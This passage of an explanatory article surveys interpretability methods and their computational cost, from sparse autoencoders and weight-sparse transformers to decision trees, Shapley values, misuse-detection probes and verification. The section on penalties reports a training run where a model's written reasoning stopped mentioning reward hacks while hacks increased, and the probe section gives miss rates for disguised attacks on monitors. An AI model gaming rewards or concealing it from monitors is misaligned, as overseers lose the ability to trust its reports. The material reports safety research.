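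One test used images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in the corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch matched the digit, so a network could identify the digit from the patch alone. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network relied on the patches and did badly on the test, while a network penalised for relying on them learned to recognise the digits themselves.

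The method can also help when nobody has marked any inputs. The developer trains one network, records which inputs it relies on, and trains a second with a penalty for relying on them. If the second network is equally accurate, the data support at least two different explanations, and an expert can choose between them. This is one way to explore the Rashomon set, the many models that fit the data about equally well.

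The penalty only covers small changes around the training examples. A network could still give applicants from two neighbouring postcodes very different scores if its output jumped sharply between them, because the derivative would be close to zero on either side of the jump. A network that cannot use the postcode might also use a correlated feature, such as the type of housing. A lender who penalised dependence on the postcode would still need to compare decisions across neighbourhoods.

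### Sparse autoencoders and what their penalty distorts

In a large language model, the neurons themselves are hard to read. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, and one common explanation, called superposition, is that the network packs more features into its activity than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack them. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_k$, each of length 1, and describes the network's activity $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

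$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k f_k d_k, \qquad f_k \ge 0.$$

The strengths $f_k$ come from a single layer of weights applied to $x$, with any negative results set to zero. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k f_k.$$

The second term is the lasso's penalty, applied to the feature activations on each input instead of to the weights. Without it, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activity using thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

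This penalty causes the same shrinkage as before. If the true activity is 0.8 along one direction and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the best value of $f_k$ is 0.3, so the autoencoder understates how active the feature is. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest strengths on each input. This avoids the shrinkage, but the autoencoder must then use the same number of features for simple and complicated text.

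A subtler distortion is called absorption. Suppose that the word "snake" activates two real features of equal strength, one for the animal and one for words that begin with S, in directions at right angles. Using two dictionary features of strength 1 gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them needs a strength of $\sqrt2$, which gives a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours a "snake" feature that includes the first letter, and the feature for words beginning with S can stay inactive on "snake". Someone who had labelled that feature from other examples would wrongly expect it to be active. Keeping only the $K$ largest strengths encourages the same outcome, because the combined feature uses one of the $K$ places instead of two.

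*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists several other failures. Some features are never active, some are duplicates, and some split a broad concept into narrower ones. A different random start can also produce a different set of features.

It is hard to measure how serious these distortions are, because nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model whose features are known, a five-layer transformer trained on children's stories. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each MLP layer in this model has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can fire on any token. The layer's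 output is therefore a sum of at most 8 known directions, which is the type of description that a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find.

They first checked whether these neurons were interpretable. All 20 that they examined by hand had a recognisable meaning, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. They also had an AI model describe 100 neurons and then use each description to predict when the neuron would fire. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that modelled the stories equally well and 50% for guessing.

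They then trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and, for each true direction, found the closest direction in its dictionary by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was 0.465. Random directions would score about 0.23, because some of the 8,192 would be fairly close by luck. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input instead of from the output itself, scored 0.709.

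Yet the autoencoder had reproduced the layer's output well, with a normalised squared error of only 0.038, so low error is weak evidence that the features are the ones the network uses. The test was also easier than applying either method to an ordinary model, because the researchers supplied the correct number of features and the correct number that could be active at once, which nobody would know in practice.

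The dictionary may also be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons give about as sparse a description of a language model's computations as autoencoder features do, and used those neurons to trace circuits.

### Networks whose weights are mostly zero

A sparse autoencoder simplifies a description of the network without changing the network. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the network itself. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections for a person to follow.

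Gao and colleagues used a constraint instead of a penalty. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts with all its weights, and the permitted fraction falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survives. The program also limits activity, usually to the strongest quarter of the values at each point. In their comparison, a smooth penalty on the number of non-zero weights gave slightly worse predictions than the constraint at every level of sparsity.

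The models learned from Python code written by other AI models. To test whether they were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For example:

- closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it;
- closing a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list;
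- deciding whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines how the program can add to it;
- opening a file for reading or for writing, based on its name.

For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that can do it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, channels in an attention layer, or places where a layer reads from or writes to the network's shared memory. The connections between nodes are the non-zero weights. The program gives every node a switch and sets the switches by minimising the loss on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. It fixes each node that is switched off at its average activity over the training text. It stops at a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of 86%.

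Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well overall. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's at any given loss.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works in two steps.

1. When the model reads the opening quotation mark, an early MLP layer activates two neurons. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
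2. When the string is about to end, an attention head (a unit that copies information from earlier tokens) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient for the tasks by fixing every node outside a circuit at its average, and the models could still do the tasks. To test whether the circuits were necessary, they fixed the few nodes in a circuit and left the rest of the network running, and performance collapsed. A circuit could pass the first test and fail the second if the model had another way to get the same answer.

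They also used a circuit to predict mistakes that they had not yet seen. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and it uses two if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. So the model should close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused it to close a simple list with two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method.

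This is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because the predictions could easily have been wrong. But they picked their three detailed examples partly because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The circuits were also less tidy for harder tasks. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The main channels for counting brackets have 283, and other parts omitted from the researchers' description add 1,217 more. Some nodes also do unrelated work elsewhere.

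### What sparsity costs

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability reduces accuracy on tabular data, but in these models there is a clear trade-off. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model can have both smaller circuits and better predictions. If the total number of weights grows while the number of non-zero weights stays the same, there are more places to put the connections during training, and each neuron has fewer of them.

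Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. They explain in their appendix that graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not fill such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Training also requires calculating updates for the zero weights, because any of them might need to become non-zero again. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but they say that scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense ones.

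In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new, weight-sparse model as a downside that his team accepts because the circuits come out so clean. The team had not managed to scale past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect to train a leading model this way.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They left the dense model unchanged and trained a new sparse model alongside connecting layers, called bridges, that translate each model's activity into the other's. They then found the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar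 edit on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest that a sparse model trained this way might need to cover only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would require much less computation.

### Can a person read a single weight?

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested whether they could briefly describe when a given weight matters across all the text a model is likely to process.

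They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had an AI model write up to 100 short rules for recognising those places. They then removed the weight everywhere except where a rule applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and keeping it only where the rule applies raises the loss by just 0.00004, the rule has recovered 90% of the effect. Next they kept the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect and its opposite recovered at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would pass without explaining anything.

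One weight in the OpenAI model matters when the current word is "import" or "from". The researchers scored every rule again on ten fresh samples of text to exclude lucky results. The table shows the share of non-zero weights that reliably passed.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of short stories | 1.5% |
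| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same design apart from sparsity, so sparsity probably accounts for most of the difference between them. The exact percentages are less certain, because using a different AI model to write the rules changed them by up to about 30 percentage points on the researchers' less strict test. The order of the four models stayed the same.

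Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivial to interpret, so most of the weights in a sparse model have an explanation. This is true but not very helpful, because only the non-zero weights affect the model's output, and at least 85% of those had no reliable rule. Some may follow patterns that the rules could not easily express, such as whether a word refers to a person. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, and finding out what it computes would still require tracing the circuit.

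### Attempts to scale up

Later work has mostly looked for cheaper kinds of sparsity. The network that Korznikov and colleagues built has ordinary dense weights and restricts only how many neurons can fire. They trained 35 versions and found that the loss roughly followed

$$\text{Loss} = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP layers relative to the rest of the network and $K$ is the number of neurons that can fire at once. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider brings it back down. Their main model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense model with the same loss.

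The model's circuits were also small. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. But when the researchers switched those neurons off, a fifth of the original probability remained, so the circuit was not the model's only way of producing the answer. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons also reproduced 95% of the original probability.

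Korznikov and colleagues see this as a path towards larger interpretable models, because some current designs already have very wide layers that are only partly active at any time. However, their formula comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories and may not hold for much larger models.

Another approach starts from an existing dense model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the model's weight matrices into sparse factors and looks for circuits in those factors, which avoids training a separate sparse model. According to Barez and colleagues, training with sparse weights still took a lot of compute and was still limited in model size in November 2026.

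### When the penalty spoils the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking. Reward hacking means learning in training to get a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack might seem sensible.

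Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google did this by accident in one training run, when a penalty for hacking reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

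If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the number of hacks fall from 89 to 80 and thought that the problem was shrinking. The penalty was probably responsible, because in a comparable run where it could not affect the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before. The experiment was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

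The penalty on circuit size can make evidence unreliable in a similar way. Gao and colleagues call size "only a proxy for interpretability", and their pruning program searches directly for small circuits that do well on a task. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated their work with new models trained on short stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task of choosing between "he" and "she". By choosing which nodes to remove, it had apparently built a circuit for a task the model had never learned.

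Even on a sensible task, a circuit could differ from the model it came from. Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", and pruned the model only on examples with a man and a woman. A circuit can solve all of these by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first name or the pronoun that doesn't match the second. On new sentences with two men or two women, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits were wrong on almost all of these new sentences.

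Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also switched the removed nodes off completely, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. Drori chose this early on because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have described the models more faithfully. With averages, the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 100 nodes.

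## What does interpretability cost in computation, and when does it save any?

Interpretability requires a computer either to search for a model that a person can read or to compute explanations of an unreadable one. Someone then has to spend time reading the result. The search usually happens once, but a lender may need to compute a new explanation for every applicant.

### Why the best small tree is hard to find

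GOSDT, the program that finds optimal sparse trees, can rule out huge groups of trees without building them, but it can still run for a very long time. The underlying problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

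*Proper decision trees* (2025) cites the original proof for decision trees, which Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest published in 1976. A simpler argument also shows why the smallest tree is hard to find. Suppose a hospital wants to hire as few translators as possible to cover 20 languages. This is an example of the set cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. We can turn it into a problem about trees:

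1. Make a table with a row for each language and a column for each translator. Enter 1 if the translator speaks the language and 0 otherwise, and label all these rows "yes".
2. Add a last row that contains only zeros, and label it "no".
3. Find the smallest tree that classifies every row correctly.

The last row takes the "no" branch at every question. If a language took the same branches, it would end in the same leaf as the last row, and the tree would get one of them wrong. So the translators on that path must together cover all 20 languages. Conversely, any group of translators that covers the languages gives a correct tree, which asks about each translator in turn and predicts "yes" at the first 1. The smallest correct tree therefore has exactly one more leaf than the smallest group has translators, and a quick way to find the tree would also solve the hospital's problem quickly.

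NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case. On many real datasets, particularly those with few features, GOSDT finishes in seconds.

### Giving up the guarantee

Greedy programs are fast, but *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which greedy trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal ones, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets. A greedy program can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose applicants repay exactly when their answers to two questions are the same. Each answer may predict nothing on its own, so a greedy program could pass over both questions.

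Babbar and colleagues' program, SPLIT, first searches for the best questions in the top levels of a decision tree, assuming that a greedy program will complete every branch. It then keeps those questions and replaces each greedy branch with the best subtree for the cases that reach it. This works because the lower questions in near-optimal trees are mostly the ones a greedy program would choose.

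With $k$ yes-or-no features and $d$ levels of questions, an exact search may have to consider on the order of $(2k)^d$ subproblems. For 100 features and five levels, this is 320 billion. If SPLIT searches the top two of five levels carefully, its work grows with $k^3$ instead of $k^5$, so doubling the number of features multiplies the work by about 8 instead of 32.

On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds and SPLIT about 10, with similar results on test data. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, usually took about a second. It runs in polynomial time but is not guaranteed to find the best tree, so its speed does not conflict with the NP-hardness of finding that tree. When the penalty on leaves is so high that the best tree is tiny, GOSDT also takes only about a second, and SPLIT can be slightly slower.

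Babbar and colleagues prove that SPLIT never does worse than a comparable greedy program on the training objective. But the user loses GOSDT's certificate, a bound on how far the tree could be from the best one. For most lenders this is probably a good trade, since the certificate applies only to past loans.

The saving is larger when computing the whole Rashomon set of near-optimal trees. On ten resampled versions of the bicycle data, the exact method took 14,330 seconds (about four hours) and the approximate one took 194 seconds. The approximation is less reliable on some data. On HIV data, only 243 of the 460 trees it returned belonged to the true set, although 98% came within 0.01 of qualifying.

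### Dividing a prediction among the features

A common way to explain a decision made by an unreadable model is to divide the prediction among the features. SHAP, which Selbæk and Hammer used to draw curves for black boxes, does this with the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when the features in the set $S$ have this applicant's values and the other features take their values from other applicants. With $p$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

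$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \text{other features}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the change in the prediction when we add feature $j$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change over all orderings.

Suppose a model gives applicants an 80% probability of repayment on average. For one applicant, the prediction is 60% with only late payments filled in, 75% with only the debt ratio, and 40% with both. Late payments lower the probability by 20 points if they are filled in first and by 35 if they are filled in second, so their Shapley value is the average, −27.5 points. The debt ratio's value is the average of −5 and −20, or −12.5 points. The two values add up to −40 points, the difference between this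 applicant's prediction and the average.

Two features have four subsets, and each further feature doubles that number, so 20 features have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. If each $v(S)$ is an average over 1,000 other applicants, the exact calculation takes about a billion predictions. At a million predictions a second, that takes 17 minutes for one applicant. With 30 features it would take 12 days.

Some models have a structure that makes this unnecessary. In a linear model, a feature changes the log-odds by the same amount whichever features come before it, so

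$$\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average. In a GAM with one curve per feature, the Shapley value is the height of the curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height.

For a decision tree, we can treat each leaf separately and add up the results, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. Whether an applicant reaches a leaf depends only on the questions on the path to it. In a tree with five levels, these questions involve at most five features, which have 32 subsets. Every other feature has a Shapley value of zero for that leaf. The tree has at most 32 leaves, so the calculation needs at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 values, even if the lender adds another hundred features. For deeper trees, programs use formulas that avoid listing the subsets.

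The same method works for XGBoost, because XGBoost adds up the predictions of many trees. A model can therefore be quick to explain even when it is impossible for a person to read.

A neural network can combine all its features at once, so it generally offers no such shortcut. Programs therefore estimate the Shapley values by averaging over randomly chosen orders of the features. With 20 features, a thousand random orders need about 20,000 values of $v$, far fewer than the million or so needed for an exact calculation, but halving the error takes four times as many orders.

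### Which questions about a model are hard?

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing models by how hard it is to answer questions about them. They studied models that make a yes-or-no decision from yes-or-no features. In the table below, "tree-type" covers a class that includes decision trees, and "easy" means a computer can find the answer in polynomial time.

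| Question | Tree-type model | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest answers an applicant would have to change to get a different decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular answers guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of answers that guarantees the decision? | NP-complete | Easy | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
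| With some answers fixed, how many possible applicants would be approved? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems that are in NP. coNP-complete problems are comparably hard, but a yes answer requires a proof that no counterexample exists. Computer scientists widely believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete and #P-complete problems are even harder.

The first question shows why the models differ. For a tree, the program looks at every leaf with the opposite decision and counts how many of the applicant's answers would have to change to reach it. For a linear classifier, it changes one answer at a time, starting with the one that moves the score furthest, until the decision changes. In a neural network, two changes may cancel out or work only together, so the program may have to try very many combinations.

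Counting the possible applicants that a model accepts is harder for a linear classifier than for a tree. In a tree, a leaf that follows three questions covers exactly one-eighth of all possible applicants, so a program can simply add up the leaves that accept. For a linear classifier with arbitrary weights, there is no known quick way to count the combinations of answers whose total passes the threshold. Counting is easy for scores like 2HELPS2B, because their points are small whole numbers and a program can tally how many combinations lead to each total.

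Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute for networks, because a quick way to calculate them for any network would give a quick way to count the inputs that a yes-or-no network accepts. The Shapley values for a prediction add up to that prediction minus the average prediction. If every possible input is equally likely, the average output of a yes-or-no network is the share of inputs that it accepts.

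These results support the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but they do not rank trees against linear models. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability. One reason for caution is that the time is measured relative to the size of the model, so a tree with a million leaves counts as easy although nobody could read it.

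### What changed in October 2026

Researchers who wanted to show that a problem takes exponential time often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because NP-hardness alone does not imply it. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses.

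In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that the hypothesis is false. The proof gives an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/ \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, so the running time is eventually below $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$. It still grows much faster than any polynomial.

Finding the best tree remains NP-hard, and every entry in the table above still holds, because none of these results relied on the hypothesis. Arguments that used the hypothesis to show that some search must take exponential time no longer work. Their conclusions may still be true, as the theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but they would need new proofs.

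The algorithm does not necessarily speed up other hard problems either. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a search for the best tree could also add too many.

The algorithm won't help anyone in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

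### Explaining a large language model

A language model has no short list of features to which a prediction can be attributed, so researchers first have to find some, often with sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes one of the largest collections of these autoencoders published at the time. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of them, mostly on the layers of two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each. Together they contain more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

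The work used more than 20% of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The team also saved the models' internal activity to disk, which took about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of storage. A layer that outputs 3,500 numbers per token, at two bytes each, produces 28,000 gigabytes over 4 billion tokens, and the team repeated this for every layer.

The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes for it, five times as much as before, and trained more than a trillion weights. Other researchers can download the results, so they do not have to repeat this work. But a new model needs new autoencoders, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that Google DeepMind's team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

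### Hours of reading

Naming features takes time too. If a person spent one minute on each of Gemma Scope's 30 million features, it would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore usually have another AI model write the descriptions. Tracing a circuit takes even longer. Gao and colleagues needed about a day per circuit, even in a network designed for such tracing.

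For smaller models, reading time depends on whether people read the model or its explanations. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and an officer spends two minutes reading a SHAP explanation of each, the reading takes about 3,300 hours a year, or two full-time jobs. Staff can learn a six-line scorecard in an afternoon, and the points are then enough to explain each decision. The 1,000 seconds that GOSDT took on the bicycle data is short by comparison, since the program runs once and people may read the tree for years.

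### Cheaper models

Scoring systems are the clearest case of interpretability saving computation. A computer has to search for the point values once, but a doctor can then calculate a patient's 2HELPS2B score at the bedside with six small additions. A short score also saves the work of collecting the features it leaves out.

Pruning can reduce the storage and computation a neural network needs by removing weights or neurons that contribute little. If the removed weights are scattered, the network takes up less storage but, like a weight-sparse network, may run no faster on a graphics processor. Removing whole neurons does save time. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. Removing half the neurons on each side leaves 250,000 weights, so the layer needs a quarter of the multiplications.

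In distillation, a developer trains a small surrogate, the student, and then uses it in place of the original model, the teacher. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use, so a student with 1 billion weights needs about a hundredth of the computation of a teacher with 100 billion. Most of the computation in distillation goes into running the teacher on the training text. Distillation therefore reduces total computation once the student has processed slightly more text than it was trained on.

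A model that needs less computation is also more readable if it has fewer parts to follow and each part still means something to the reader. A scorecard that drops 30 of its 36 features meets both conditions, as does a student model that is a small decision tree, but the pruned layer with 250,000 weights does not. Pruning neurons may make a network harder to interpret, because each remaining neuron may have to serve more unrelated functions. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which is also common, cuts the memory by three-quarters but leaves the model just as hard to interpret.

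A very small model can be unreadable. A program could compress 100 facts about an applicant into five weighted mixtures and base the decision on those. The model would have only five weights, but nobody could say what any of them meant. Conversely, the weight-sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained are more readable than ordinary ones but take far more computation to run.

### Probes instead of a second model

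Companies that run language models often want to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but this can double the computation. They can instead use a probe, a small classifier that takes the first model's internal activity as input. The simplest probe is a logistic regression like the lending model, with this activity in place of the applicant's features. It needs little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activity to produce its answer.

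*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with language models instructed to look for such requests. The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The last two columns give the share of attacks each monitor missed in very long prompts and in prompts where an AI had disguised the request.

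| Monitor | Overall error | Missed in long prompts | Missed when disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 2.64% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models and was nearly as accurate overall, but it missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash. The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens hardly affects the average over 900,000. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Taking the highest score can cause false alarms because a long harmless prompt has many chances to trigger one, and one probe of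 this general kind flagged 82% of such prompts.

The best arrangement used the probe for the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the computation, although the margins of error were wide.

A later probe did better than a language model on its main test. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 weights on activations from Beam, a Reflection AI model with 501 billion weights. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. In new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, and the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%.

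The comparison gives the probe an advantage because it was trained on about a million passages that an AI had labelled under the same policy as the test, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. On single requests, language models were better at keeping false alarms low. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions and the probe judged every token.

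Even a small probe slows the system somewhat. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the four graphics processors that served Beam reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Putting the probe on a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but the company then pays for a quarter more hardware, so output per processor falls by about 20%. Sharing the original four is cheaper, so a fifth makes sense only if speed matters more than cost.

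Neither of the better probes is readable, and their alerts come with a score but no reason. But Alfano and colleagues trained their probe to find the harmful passage within a conversation. Half of their test conversations were longer than 19,000 tokens, so a reviewer who can start at the flagged passage has much less to read.

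## What can be verified about a learned model?

A lender can prove that an extra late payment never raises a score from a logistic regression by checking the sign of one weight. For a neural network, the lender would usually need a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs. Either way, a proof needs three things:

- a specification, such as "the output stays below 1.5";
- the set of inputs it covers, which could be every possible applicant or only slightly altered versions of one photograph;
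- a sound method, which never reports a proof of something false.

A sound method can still fail to prove something true. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a counterexample. A test can also find a counterexample, but no number of tests can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs.

### A network with two units

Consider a network with two inputs, $x$ and $z$, each between 0 and 1, and the output

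$$\text{ReLU}(x-z) + \text{ReLU}(z-x).$$

A ReLU, the most common unit in verification research, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. We want to prove that the output is always below 1.5.

The simplest sound method tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity could take. Since $x-z$ lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second does too, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification.

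The true maximum is 1. The interval method overestimates it because it treats the two units separately, although they can never both be positive. We can fix this by splitting the inputs into two cases:

- If $x \ge z$, the output is $x-z$, which is at most 1.
- If $x < z$, the output is $z-x$, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so the output is always below 1.5.

Splitting soon takes a lot of computation, because each ReLU is either on or off and every extra unit can double the number of cases. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many combinations are impossible, but the verifier has to work out which. The general problem is NP-hard, because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT formulas.

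Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Let $s = x-z$. For $s$ between −1 and 1, the graph of $\text{ReLU}(s)$ never rises above the straight line from 0 to 1, which is $(s+1)/2$. In the same way, $\text{ReLU}(-s)$ is at most $(1-s)/2$. Adding the two bounds gives

$$\frac{s+1}{2} + \frac{1-s}{2} = 1.$$

The $s$ cancels because the linear bounds preserve both units' dependence on the same inputs. The best current verifiers carry bounds like these through every layer and split only where the bounds are too loose. They don't need to split a unit that cannot switch. If $x$ is at least 0.6 and $z$ is at most 0.4, for instance, the first ReLU is always on and the second is always off.

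### From aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

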